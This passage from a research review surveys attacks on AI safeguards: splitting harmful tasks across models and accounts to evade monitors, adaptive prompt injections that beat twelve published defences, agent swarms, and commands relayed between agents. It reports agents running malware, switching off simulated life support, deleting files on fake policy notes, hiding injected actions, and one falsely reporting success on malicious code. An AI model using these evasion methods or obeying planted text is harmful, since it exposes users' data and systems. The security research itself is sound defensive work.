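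In the extreme case, the filter allows only two replies. An attacker could let one stand for 0 and the other for 1, then ask for a forbidden answer one bit at a time. This would be extremely slow and assumes that nothing blocks the prompts, but it shows that making the filter stricter doesn't eliminate the problem.

The weak point in the argument is *S*, because the attacker has to know how the pieces fit together, and in some cases that knowledge is most of what the attacker needs. Glukhov and colleagues point out that every forbidden text is made of permitted letters, but you learn nothing from a model that supplies letters unless you already know the text. The novice whom Sharma and colleagues worry about lacks *S*. Mosaic prompts therefore look most dangerous when the attacker understands the plan and needs help with the hard parts, unless something else can supply the plan.

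### A strong guarded model and a weak unguarded one

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) observed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many harmful tasks have a part that is hard but innocent and a part that is harmful but easy. An attacker can give the first part to a strong model with good safety training and the second to a weak open model with little or no safety training, without having to jailbreak either.

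In one experiment, the attacker wanted working code with a deliberate security hole. A strong model from the Claude 3 family wrote a sound program from a prompt that didn't mention the hole, and a weak model then added it. Pairing Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 70B produced the largest gain. The pair succeeded in 43% of cases, compared with at most about 3% for either model alone. The gain was smaller when the weak model was already fairly good at the task. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, went from 25% alone to 31% with Opus.

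Jones and colleagues also tried tasks that are hard for a person to divide. The weak model invented three harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as worked examples. For hacking scripts, this raised the best weak model's success rate from 11% to 22%. Combinations of models also did better at making explicit images and writing manipulative tweets, although GPT-4 simulated the tweets' readers.

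To test whether the second model made the difference, the researchers ran the same divided procedure with one model doing every part, and this usually helped little. Success tended to rise as either model got stronger. The evidence is limited because a language model wrote the coding and hacking tasks, GPT-4 judged most of the results, and the models tested are now very old.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built 50 multiple-choice biology questions for *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, choosing ones that well-guarded models refuse and weak models get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1% of them correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 19%. When a small open model split each question into innocent-looking parts, put those to GPT-5 and combined the answers, it got 51% right. Comparing this with 1% overstates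 the attack's benefit, since someone facing a refusal could still guess, but 51% is also well above what guessing would achieve. Splitting the task helped most against the models that were best at refusing. On models with looser safety training, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary jailbreaks did as well or better.

None of these experiments ran against Constitutional Classifiers. Some participants in Anthropic's 2025 bounty tried breaking a task into harmless-looking parts, and no one got through all ten questions. That is mildly reassuring, but the bounty graded Claude's own replies and didn't measure what a second model could build from replies that Claude was right to give.

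### Joining the pieces by account

A company can respond by looking at more than one conversation. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same argument, lists user monitoring among the standard tools that security engineers use when they can't solve a problem outright. Brown and colleagues propose that a provider keep a running record of each customer's queries and block the customer once the record as a whole points to misuse. They call this a stateful defence and report that it shows promise, but it requires the provider to know which queries come from the same person.

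Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, asked what happens when the provider doesn't know whether accounts belong to the same person. Three accounts might each request a different piece of a harmful program. They could belong to three strangers doing ordinary work, or to one attacker who puts the pieces together offline. The provider's records are identical in both, so no monitor working from those records can tell the cases apart. Reading the model's answers as well doesn't help, because the answers follow from the same requests.

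A monitor can still be useful if most honest customers who ask for such pieces have long-standing accounts, because a new account is then suspicious. This advantage disappears once attackers can retry, since with each block they lose only a throwaway account and learn a little about what gets through. Sun and colleagues tested this with 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of code. They required monitors to refuse no more than 1% of those honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten monitors either broke these limits or failed to stop the attacks. An attacker with a fixed plan succeeded 47% of the time, and one who learned from each block succeeded 99% of the time.

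They suggest more reliable identity checks, or making new accounts expensive. Either could work well for a single company, which is the case they studied. With several companies, an attacker could get around even perfect identity checks by getting one piece from Anthropic and another from OpenAI, under a real name both times, and joining them with an open model on a home computer. Each company would have a complete record of what the customer asked it, and each record would look harmless. To connect the records, the companies would have to share what their customers ask, which would reduce those customers' privacy, and they would still have no record of how the open model was used.

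Monitors would also have trouble telling honest users from attackers. An orchestrator that divides a job among subagents from different companies sends each one a fragment with little context, so to any one company, an ordinary multi-agent product can look much like an attacker splitting up a task.

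## Prompt injection: twelve defences tested against attackers who adapt

Splitting up a harmful task gets it past content classifiers because each piece looks harmless. A prompt injection can look harmless without being split, because an ordinary request becomes an attack when a third party inserts it into text the model reads.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described indirect prompt injection, an attack made possible when search assistants and email tools began feeding models text from other people. Researchers had previously assumed that attackers would type to the model directly. In an indirect attack, the attacker could plant instructions on a web page for a model to retrieve, email them to the victim, or trick the victim into pasting them into a chat. In one demonstration, Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, followed instructions hidden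 from the user on an open web page. Greshake and colleagues compared letting a model process untrusted text to running a stranger's program.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed in 2025 that this could happen in a major commercial product. Researchers at Aim Security found that one email could make Copilot collect internal data and send it to an outsider, without the victim clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes how the attack got past three defences. The email's wording evaded Microsoft's injection classifier, an alternative link format got past the filter that removes links, and a Microsoft Teams service on the list of approved addresses passed the data on. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, fixed it, and reported no known use against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*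 (2026). The same paper describes a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, where the stolen data left from the provider's servers, so the victim's own network monitoring could miss it.

### One attack loop, run four ways

Aim Security's researchers wrote their email to get past Copilot's particular defences. Most published tests of defences don't adapt the attack in this way, and instead use a fixed set of attacks or a general search algorithm. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, whose team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences with methods chosen to suit each one. Designers of most of these defences had reported success rates near zero for attackers.

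All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the most promising ones to decide what to propose next. The four versions differ mainly in what generates the candidates.

The gradient version is the greedy coordinate gradient search, which uses the model's weights to choose which tokens to swap. Nasr and colleagues used it against only one defence because they consider gradient methods still unreliable for text. In the reinforcement learning version, a language model without safety training spends five rounds writing an attack, reading the target's response and its score, and trying again. It runs 32 of these sessions on each test case, and training adjusts its weights to favour attacks that scored well.

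The search version keeps a database of promising attacks. In each round, a language model rewrites some of them using comments and scores from a second model, and the best results supply material for the next round. The attacking model's weights stay fixed. The human version was an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's tool calls, and they earned more points for shorter attacks.

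Nasr and colleagues gave the automated attackers plenty of computing power and, where it helped, information about the defence. For example, when attacking a detector, the search program received the detector's confidence score after every try. An outsider emailing a stranger's assistant would normally learn much less. But an outsider can often buy the same product and practise on a private account, and security engineers generally assume that attackers know how a defence works.

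### How the twelve defences did

The table gives the highest success rate an automated attack achieved against each defence. For every defence except DataSentinel, this rate is the percentage of test cases in which the attack worked within the tries the loop allowed.

| Family | Defence | Attack | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added prompt text | Spotlighting | Search | over 95 |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Search | over 95 |
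| | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98 |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| | MetaSecAlign | Search | 96 |
| Detectors | Protect AI | Search | over 90 |
| | PromptGuard | Search | over 90 |
| | Model Armor | Search | over 90 |
| | PIGuard | Search | 71 |
| Hidden test signals | DataSentinel | Reinforcement learning | over 80 (accuracy on the attacker's task) |
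| | MELON | Search | 76, or 95 knowing the design |

RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, and the rest defend against injection. The tests used different benchmarks and models, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences. It is more useful for comparing static and adaptive attacks on the same defence. On AgentDojo, the simulated office and banking benchmark, static attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

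A typical successful injection against Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to take before it could finish the user's request. Repeating the request does nothing against this and might help the attacker.

The attacks on trained defences mostly imitated system messages. Nasr and colleagues think these defences failed because their designers trained them on a fixed set of attacks. Researchers working on image classifiers had the same problem years earlier, and found that training gave real protection only when they kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model.

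DataSentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret code. The attacks that succeeded against it avoided anything that looked like a change of subject. For example, when the assigned task was to judge the sentiment of a text, the injection asked for a spam check that used sentiment as a clue.

MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from text in those outputs. Without any information about MELON, the search found injections that worked only in the normal run in 76% of cases. Given MELON's design, the attacking model wrote injections that told the agent to behave innocently if it was summarising, and the rate rose to 95%.

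On a subset of the scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while human contestants succeeded in all of them. The contestants' result pools the efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't mean that a typical contestant could break every defence.

### Attacks that look like office procedure

Detectors are the easiest of the four families to add to an existing product because the main model doesn't have to change. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors. Three are small classifiers built on BERT, an early language model, and trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary.

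One injection that got past the Protect AI detector was a short note about a new company policy, which required staff to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a particular temporary file. The note contains no reference to earlier instructions and no request for secrets, its tone is dull, and a real company could have such a rule. Recognising the attack would require knowing whether the policy existed, who had written the note and whether the user wanted the file deleted. None of this is in the text, so a larger classifier given the same text would have the same difficulty.

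A stricter detector would catch more of these notes, but it would also block real office procedures. The detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 90% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary documents. Out of a million documents, it would flag 90 injections and about 10,000 harmless documents. An agent that skipped all the flagged documents would be a nuisance to use, and a person asked to check them would soon stop paying attention.

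Capable models can be fooled in the same way. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted injections in the files, settings and terminal output that agents met during 40 long computing tasks. GPT-5 carried out the attacker's instructions in 26% of attacked runs and still completed the user's task in 94% of them. It often treated the injected step as a normal prerequisite and did both jobs, so a user who checked only whether the work was finished would not have noticed the attack.

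Nguyen and colleagues also tried general safety classifiers on a harder subset, where attacks succeeded in 58% of runs without a defence. Llama Guard and Qwen Guard each lowered this to about 44%. That is a poor result, but these guards look for harmful content in conversations, and an injected shell command may contain none. Adding explicit warnings to the agent's prompt cut success to 14%. However, the attacks were fixed, and prompt defences had also looked excellent against fixed attacks in 2025.

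### A public contest in late 2025

The twelve defences were mostly research prototypes or add-ons. A contest in late 2025 tested the resistance that large companies had trained into their own models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the contest, which the security company Gray Swan ran with sponsorship from AI companies and Britain's AI Security Institute. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

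To succeed, an attack had to do its damage and keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. A hidden instruction in a marketing email makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with 8.5%. The rates are much higher when counted by scenario. Contestants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds (35%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes also kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate as attempts increased, so the contestants don't seem to have been running out of ideas.

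Dziemian and colleagues then replayed a selection of the successful attacks on other models. Of these, the attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, succeeded on Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore gain a lot by practising on the most resistant model available. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

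Unlike real attackers, contestants could read the conversation up to the point of injection and knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause. Most of the models also had their extended reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to fool. But each attack had only one turn to work, and Dziemian and colleagues present their rates as an upper limit only for single-turn attacks.

### Training an attacker to train the defender

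OpenAI responded by automating the attacker and using its attacks in training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built from GPT-5.5 solely to attack other models. It trained against a group of defending models that were also being trained. In each round it could alter one untrusted item, such as a search result or an email, and test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack worked, and the defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.

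This supplies what the 2025 defences lacked, a stream of new attacks that get harder as the defender improves. Without several defenders to train against, GPT-Red tended to repeat one trick. Its early attacks were crude orders to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to write text that resembled the defender's private reasoning, and the defender continued that text as if it had written it.

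On OpenAI's copy of the Gray Swan contest, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack GPT-Red wouldn't consider. GPT-Red also succeeded against an AI agent that runs a vending machine at OpenAI's office, setting prices and taking orders over Slack. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

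OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against the new model succeeded on the copy of the contest, with no protection outside the model. OpenAI also reports a 0.05% failure rate for direct injections, which arrive in the chat itself and not in a document or web page.

We would expect a model to resist the attacker it trained against. The harder test used the strongest of GPT-Red's attacks and kinds of task that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of GPT-5.6's training. In that test, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from a little over 50% to 89%. The improvement is real and extends beyond the training examples, but the researchers acknowledge that robustness "remains far from solved".

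### Gemini against a swarm of agents

By autumn 2026, the human-written attacks from the Gray Swan contest had almost stopped working on the best models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether the problem was solved or the attacks had just become too weak, in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026). They tested their own company's models and three open-weight ones.

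They wrote 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants the agent to make a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user is booking a tutoring session, and the injected text is meant to make the agent record a particular blood pressure and heart rate in a health tracker. The attack succeeds only if the agent calls the right tool with almost exactly the right details.

Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals so that they could measure obedience to untrusted text separately from knowledge of what is dangerous. A model might refuse to steal a password because it recognises theft, but still obey almost any other instruction in a web page. The researchers also argue that an attacker could chain harmless actions into a harmful one. However, obeying a harmless instruction is less serious than stealing a password, and some of these models would probably have resisted an openly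 criminal request.

The attacker was 16 copies of one model, in eight teams of two that each started with a different strategy. The copies posted notes on shared boards, could see the best attempts so far, and had 20 tries each, or 320 in total. The next table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every try when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon.

| Target | After 150 tries | After 320 tries |
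|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon was far more resistant than anything else tested, but attacks still succeeded against it in a third of the scenarios. About two thirds of those successes came after the 150th try, so a test limited to 150 tries would have made the model look much safer. Attacks on the open-weight models succeeded almost every time. This matters for multi-agent systems, where a developer may use a cheap open model to do the reading.

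A better attacking model also made a large difference. When one of the three Flash models ran the swarm, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario for the first 150 tries. As the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon was better at abandoning weak ideas and at making the attacker's tool call look like something the user's task depended on. The same false prerequisite defeated Prompt Sandwiching and GPT-5. Anyone with access to a better model can use it to attack, which complicates OpenAI's hope that better models will keep defences ahead by making better training partners.

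In the main runs, Kurakin and colleagues tested the models alone. They switched off Gemini's safety classifiers and the injection defences that Google places outside the model, so the 66% doesn't measure a Google product as customers use it. In a small side test they left the outside defences on, and a swarm using GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. With those defences off, the same attacking model had broken the same target in about 89% of the main scenarios. The outside defences may explain much of the drop. But the side test also allowed only 25 tries, compared with 150 in the main runs, and its goals were openly malicious, so we can't tell from these two results how much each difference contributed.

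### What still favours the defender

Defenders have made real progress. According to Kurakin and colleagues, recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail on less than 1% of attacks carried over from the Gray Swan contest. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks in OpenAI's replay, after a person corrected one grading error. These tests are static, so they are a poor measure of resistance to someone prepared to make 320 attempts on one target. They are a fair measure of resistance to someone who copies an old attack from the internet and sends it to thousands of people, and such attackers may well be more common.

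Detectors are useful for the same reason. Nasr and colleagues broke all four but still consider them worth having, because they are easy to install and stop some unskilled attackers. An attacker may also get only one attempt before someone notices, and may learn nothing if it fails. The adaptive tests mostly remove these limits.

A defence can also rely on ordinary code instead of a model's judgement. An attacker can't persuade code to ignore a rule, and designs such as CaMeL use code to restrict an agent's actions. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested a much simpler rule on a chatbot's replies. They put three secret codes in the chatbot's system prompt and used an attacking model to try to extract them. Each round, the attacking model wrote ten attacks, building on those that had partly worked. They compared nine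 configurations, from no defence to several defences combined.

Defences that relied on added instructions looked strong for the first 25 rounds but later failed. Plain security instructions lasted 49 rounds, and a version with reminders before and after the user's text lasted 277. A screen on the chatbot's input, which combined fixed patterns with a model-based classifier, lasted only 39. Defences usually failed suddenly, leaking almost nothing for long stretches before one reply revealed the secrets.

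The exception was an output check, which blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. Nothing leaked across 500 rounds, whether the check was used alone or with the other defences. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks in total, but they describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. Swept AI, the company behind the study, sells this kind of security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

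The result is sound for a very narrow task. The check and the scoring program both searched replies for known strings, so the check would catch almost any leak that the scoring program could count. If a chatbot had spelled out a code letter by letter or put it into a simple cipher, the check would have missed the leak and the scoring program would have counted the reply as safe. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also didn't test indirect injection.

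Exact matching works when the developer can list in advance everything that must not get out. In EchoLeak, the stolen material could have been almost anything in the files Copilot could read, and no developer could have listed all of it. The note about rescheduled meetings is even harder to catch, because the agent deletes the file and then sends the user an ordinary reply.

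## A malicious command passed on by another agent: a test of 18 models

In these tests, the same agent read the hostile text and acted on it. Many products divide these jobs, for example by having one agent read documents and another run programs. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that refuse a malicious command from a user or a document will run it when another agent passes it on.

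### One command, delivered three ways

The command installed a program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. An attack succeeded only if that program ran. Lupinacci and colleagues built three small applications to deliver it.

- **Direct:** an agent with access to a terminal receives the command in the user's message.
- **Document:** someone has hidden the command in a document that the agent can look up. The user asks an ordinary question, and the agent finds the command while looking for the answer.
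- **Another agent:** a reading agent finds the command in a document and asks a terminal agent to run it.

The researchers used six prompts for each attack, pairing each of three forms of the command with each of two messages. In one message, they demanded immediate execution and replaced some letters with numbers to get past filters. In the other, they told the model to ignore its knowledge of a topic and not to answer anything until it had run the command.

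The direct command compromised 17 of the 18 models, the document compromised 15, and the request from another agent compromised all 18. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which are now old. Llama 4 resisted both the direct command and the document, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted only the document, but all three ran the command when another agent requested it. Users would probably not have noticed, because with the most effective prompts the agents also answered the user's question normally.

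Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker checks to requests from other agents than to requests from people, though their experiment doesn't show that the sender made the difference. They blame safety training, which they think focuses on conversations with humans. If they are right, developers could fix much of the problem by training models on conversations between agents.

### Whether the models trusted the other agent more

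A model counted as vulnerable if any one of up to 18 trials succeeded. If the trials were independent, a model that ran the command only 10% of the time would have an 85% chance of being counted. Under a rule this strict, almost every model fails every test, and the counts for the direct command and the command passed on by another agent differ by only one model.

The results for individual prompts are more informative. Each attack was tried with six prompts on each of 18 models, making 108 combinations. The table gives the approximate percentage of combinations in which the attack worked. The last two columns separate the four models that best resisted the direct command (Llama 4, Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) from the other 14.

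| Source of the command | Models compromised | All combinations (%) | Four cautious models (%) | Other 14 models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 | 74 | 25 | 88 |
| Document | 15 of 18 | 58 | 8 | 73 |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | 81 | 75 | 83 |

Most of the models ran the command for another agent about as often as for a user. The overall increase came from the four cautious models. Models picked for their low scores tend to score higher in another test by chance, but these four also did well against the document, so something about the two-agent application probably made them much less careful.

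However, the message and the agent's job changed along with the sender. In the other two applications, the command came inside a pushy message that a cautious model could have recognised as an attack. The terminal agent received only the command. Its three-sentence system prompt included the line "You are invoked by other agents to complete specific operations," so its job was to run what other agents sent. The prompt gave it no rule for deciding what to refuse beyond a request to work securely.

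Lupinacci and colleagues also suggest that agents treat having a tool as permission to use it, which explains their results with two other tools better than the idea that models simply trust other agents. They first replaced the terminal with a tool that could only check whether a computer was reachable, and added the malicious command after the computer's address. On the three models they tried, the attack worked when the text came from a user or a document. It never worked through another agent, because the agent with the tool copied out the address and dropped the rest. When they switched to a file-search tool with a built-in option for running commands, the attack through another agent succeeded on all three models.

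In an earlier version of the paper, which tested 17 models on a narrower set of prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the command when it came from the user or the document but refused it when it came from another agent. In the later version, it ran the command from another agent on five of the six prompts. Details of the prompt can evidently change which sender looks most dangerous.

### Tests that change the stated identity

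A fair test would keep the command, the wording and the agent's job the same, and change only whether the sender is a person or an agent. No one seems to have published such a test with terminal commands, but researchers have done it with other tasks.

In *The Interlocutor Effect*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) changed one sentence that told a model who would receive its answer. The model had access to private records, such as diagnoses and account numbers, and a policy on handling them. Across four older models and 222 scenarios, plain-text responses leaked private data 83% of the time when the recipient was a person and 95% when it was an AI agent. Both figures are high because the scenarios were designed to extract data. In a less hostile set of scenarios, 12% of responses leaked.

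This partly supports Lupinacci and colleagues, but the effect is fragile. It almost disappeared when the models replied in JSON, a structured format common in software. In a follow-up on GPT-4o, the model leaked an average of 4.2 items to an ordinary user, 4.8 to a human software engineer and 5.0 to an agent. The difference between the engineer and the agent could easily be due to chance, so the model may have been responding to a technical setting rather than to an agent as such. Llama 3.3 had the largest increase in the main experiment, but a follow-up on that model found no reliable effect.

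A larger test on more recent models found the opposite. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, such as winning a promotion that would displace a superior. They then rewrote the requests so that the user claimed to be an AI agent, changing as little else as possible. This roughly doubled the odds of refusal. The odds also rose by 43% for a control set of requests that didn't shift power but that a cautious model might still refuse.

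Martorell and colleagues used single messages, gave the models no tools and switched off their extended reasoning. A stranger in a chat who claims to be an agent also differs from a known agent in the same system, which a model might reasonably treat as a colleague. Still, if models generally applied weaker checks to agents, we would expect fewer refusals here. Together, the two studies suggest that telling models they are dealing with an agent changes their behaviour, but the direction of the change depends on the task.

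### Assigned work and messages from peers

How a system prompt describes a channel can have a much larger effect. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put agents in charge of life support for four people in a simulated lunar habitat. After six routine shifts, an attacker's messages began to arrive attached to the readings the agent had to check. Over several shifts, the attacker argued that keeping the crew alive was not the agent's real task. In one script, the attacker claimed that the habitat was a rehearsal and that the agent would pass by switching off life support.

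The attack text stayed the same, but the system prompt described it as the agent's own assignment, a message from a peer or unverified text. The next table shows in how many runs the agent switched off life support, for two models that faced the same three scripts.

| Model | Own assignment | Peer message | Unverified text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 of 16 | 10 of 19 | 4 of 17 |
| Grok 4.6 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 18 | 0 of 15 |

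Grok 4.7, a newer model, switched off life support in all six runs when the prompt called the message its assignment, and in none of six when the prompt called it a peer message. A message from a peer was therefore more persuasive than unverified text for the two models in the table, but much less persuasive than an assignment. In the 2025 experiment, the system prompt made other agents' requests the terminal agent's job, which is closer to an assignment and could explain much of the agent's obedience.

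These are small samples, and Habdank chose the scripts because they had worked in earlier trials. The experiment also did not test the same message coming from a person. Some agents may have acted as if the danger were not real, since Grok 4.7 called its surroundings a simulation in 75% of runs before the attack began. Newer models did better overall. When the message was described as an assignment, GPT-6 models switched off life support in 1 of 33 runs, compared with 16 of 17 for GPT-5.6 models. However, the attacks had been tuned against the older models.

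Agents also obey people who have no authority over them. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) gave 16 models tasks such as changing a password to one the user had chosen, then planted a message from someone else asking for something different. In the password task, one of the user's contacts emailed to suggest another password. Such messages made agents fail an average of 42% of the tasks they had otherwise completed. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who didn't own the agents got them to run terminal commands and hand over 124 email records. The agents refused only requests that looked obviously suspicious. Comparing a malicious agent with an authorised user would miss this problem, because agents are often too willing to help anyone.

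### The confused deputy

The 2025 experiment shows that a check on the agent that reads documents isn't enough to protect the agent with the terminal, whether or not models treat each other as trusted sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused all six prompts when it found them in a document, but ran the command in five of the six cases when another agent sent it. A developer who ran only the document test might have considered it safe to give the model a terminal. The experiment's confound is also a security problem, because an attack that gets past the first check can reach the next agent without the wording that would have exposed it.

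Security researchers call this kind of failure the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy described in a 1988 paper. A confused deputy is a program that uses its special permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, where it recorded usage statistics, and it let users name a file for debugging output. When a user who could not write to that directory named the system's billing file, which was stored there, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

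*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) expresses the condition in terms of a set *R* of permitted pairs:

(requester, resource) ∉ *R*, but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*

For example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for all employees' salaries. The agent has access, so it looks them up. It should have used the employee's permissions instead of its own.

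The attack through another agent follows the same pattern, with more steps:

1. The attacker can put text in a document but has no access to the victim's terminal.
2. A user asks the reading agent an ordinary question, and the agent retrieves the document.
3. The reading agent doesn't need terminal access, but it can send requests to the terminal agent. It passes on the attacker's command.
4. The terminal agent receives the command without a reliable record of where it came from.
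5. It runs the command with its own permissions.
6. The operating system checks whether the terminal agent may run programs. It may, so the malware runs.

The check in the last step works as designed, but it checks the terminal agent's permission instead of the attacker's. The attacker never had the permission needed, and the operating system received the command with only the terminal agent's identity attached.

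This account can hold even if models trust agents no more than people. Trust played no part in the failure of Hardy's compiler, which used one set of permissions for two purposes and couldn't tell which purpose a file name belonged to. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar example with agents: a user asks an orchestrator to summarise invoices, and one of the invoice emails contains a request for a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the user authorised it only to read. The payment service receives valid credentials and sends the money.

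Blocking messages to privileged agents might not be enough if agents can create other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a variant in which an agent without a permission creates a new agent that has it, then delegates the forbidden action to the new agent.

### Evidence from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the 18-model test on 2026 models, though researchers have demonstrated similar attacks in other systems. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), a malicious search agent asked every other agent in a home system to help unlock the front door, and the agent that controlled the lock unlocked it. Text planted in search results could make a benign search agent send the same request.

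The closest test with a recent model is more encouraging about the model's judgement. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, built a system in which a researcher agent gathers information, a validator reviews the proposed action and an executor carries it out. The researcher and validator both used Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. When the researcher passed on a document with a forged approval, the validator never approved an unsafe action, but it also blocked 59% of the safe tasks.

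Safin and colleagues then replaced the validator with a program that approved every request, to represent an agent under an attacker's control. The executor carried out every unsafe action until it was made to check each action against a written policy itself. Requiring a signed approval made no difference if the attacker had the signing key, because the signature showed who had approved an action but not whether the action was allowed.

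## Subagent reports that steer an orchestrator: the TrustFork benchmark

In the 18-model test, a hostile command reached the agent that could run it. Subagents can also influence the orchestrator above them, because it plans its next step from what they report. Someone who can alter a report can change the plan without addressing the orchestrator directly.

### False error messages

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, call their version of this attack control-flow hijacking, the control flow being the order in which a system calls its agents. The simplest case works like this:

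1. A user asks the system to show the contents of a file.
2. The orchestrator tells a file-reading agent to open it.
3. The file begins with a fake security error, which claims that the only way to view the file is to run it as a Python program. Malicious code follows.
4. The reading agent reports the error.
5. The orchestrator treats the error as an obstacle and tells another agent to run the file, which gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

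An orchestrator that couldn't change its plan after an error would be of little use, and the attack depends on that flexibility.

Triedman and colleagues tested the attack on three open-source multi-agent frameworks, using four models that are now old. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which a malicious web page got the system to download and run the attacker's code. AutoGen appears three times because it offers several ways of choosing the next agent.

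| Framework | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58 | 88 | 88 | 33 |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65 | 98 | 78 | 38 |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73 | 100 | 73 | 60 |
| Crew AI | 62 | 43 | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90 | 88 | 14 | 2 |

The paper gives averages of 45% to 64%. Its averages for AutoGen, however, match the per-model results of a different attack, which uses a malicious local file, so two columns were probably swapped. Averaging the AutoGen figures given earlier yields 67% to 77%.

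GPT-4o never ran this kind of code when a user asked it to directly, but it did so in 58% to 90% of attempts when the request arrived as an error. Three older injection templates worked at most 1% of the time. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent identified the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but still reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then told the coding agent to run the code.

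The fake error still contains an instruction, so a guard model could learn to flag errors like it. A subagent can also mislead an orchestrator simply by recommending something dangerous.

### One risky subagent among four

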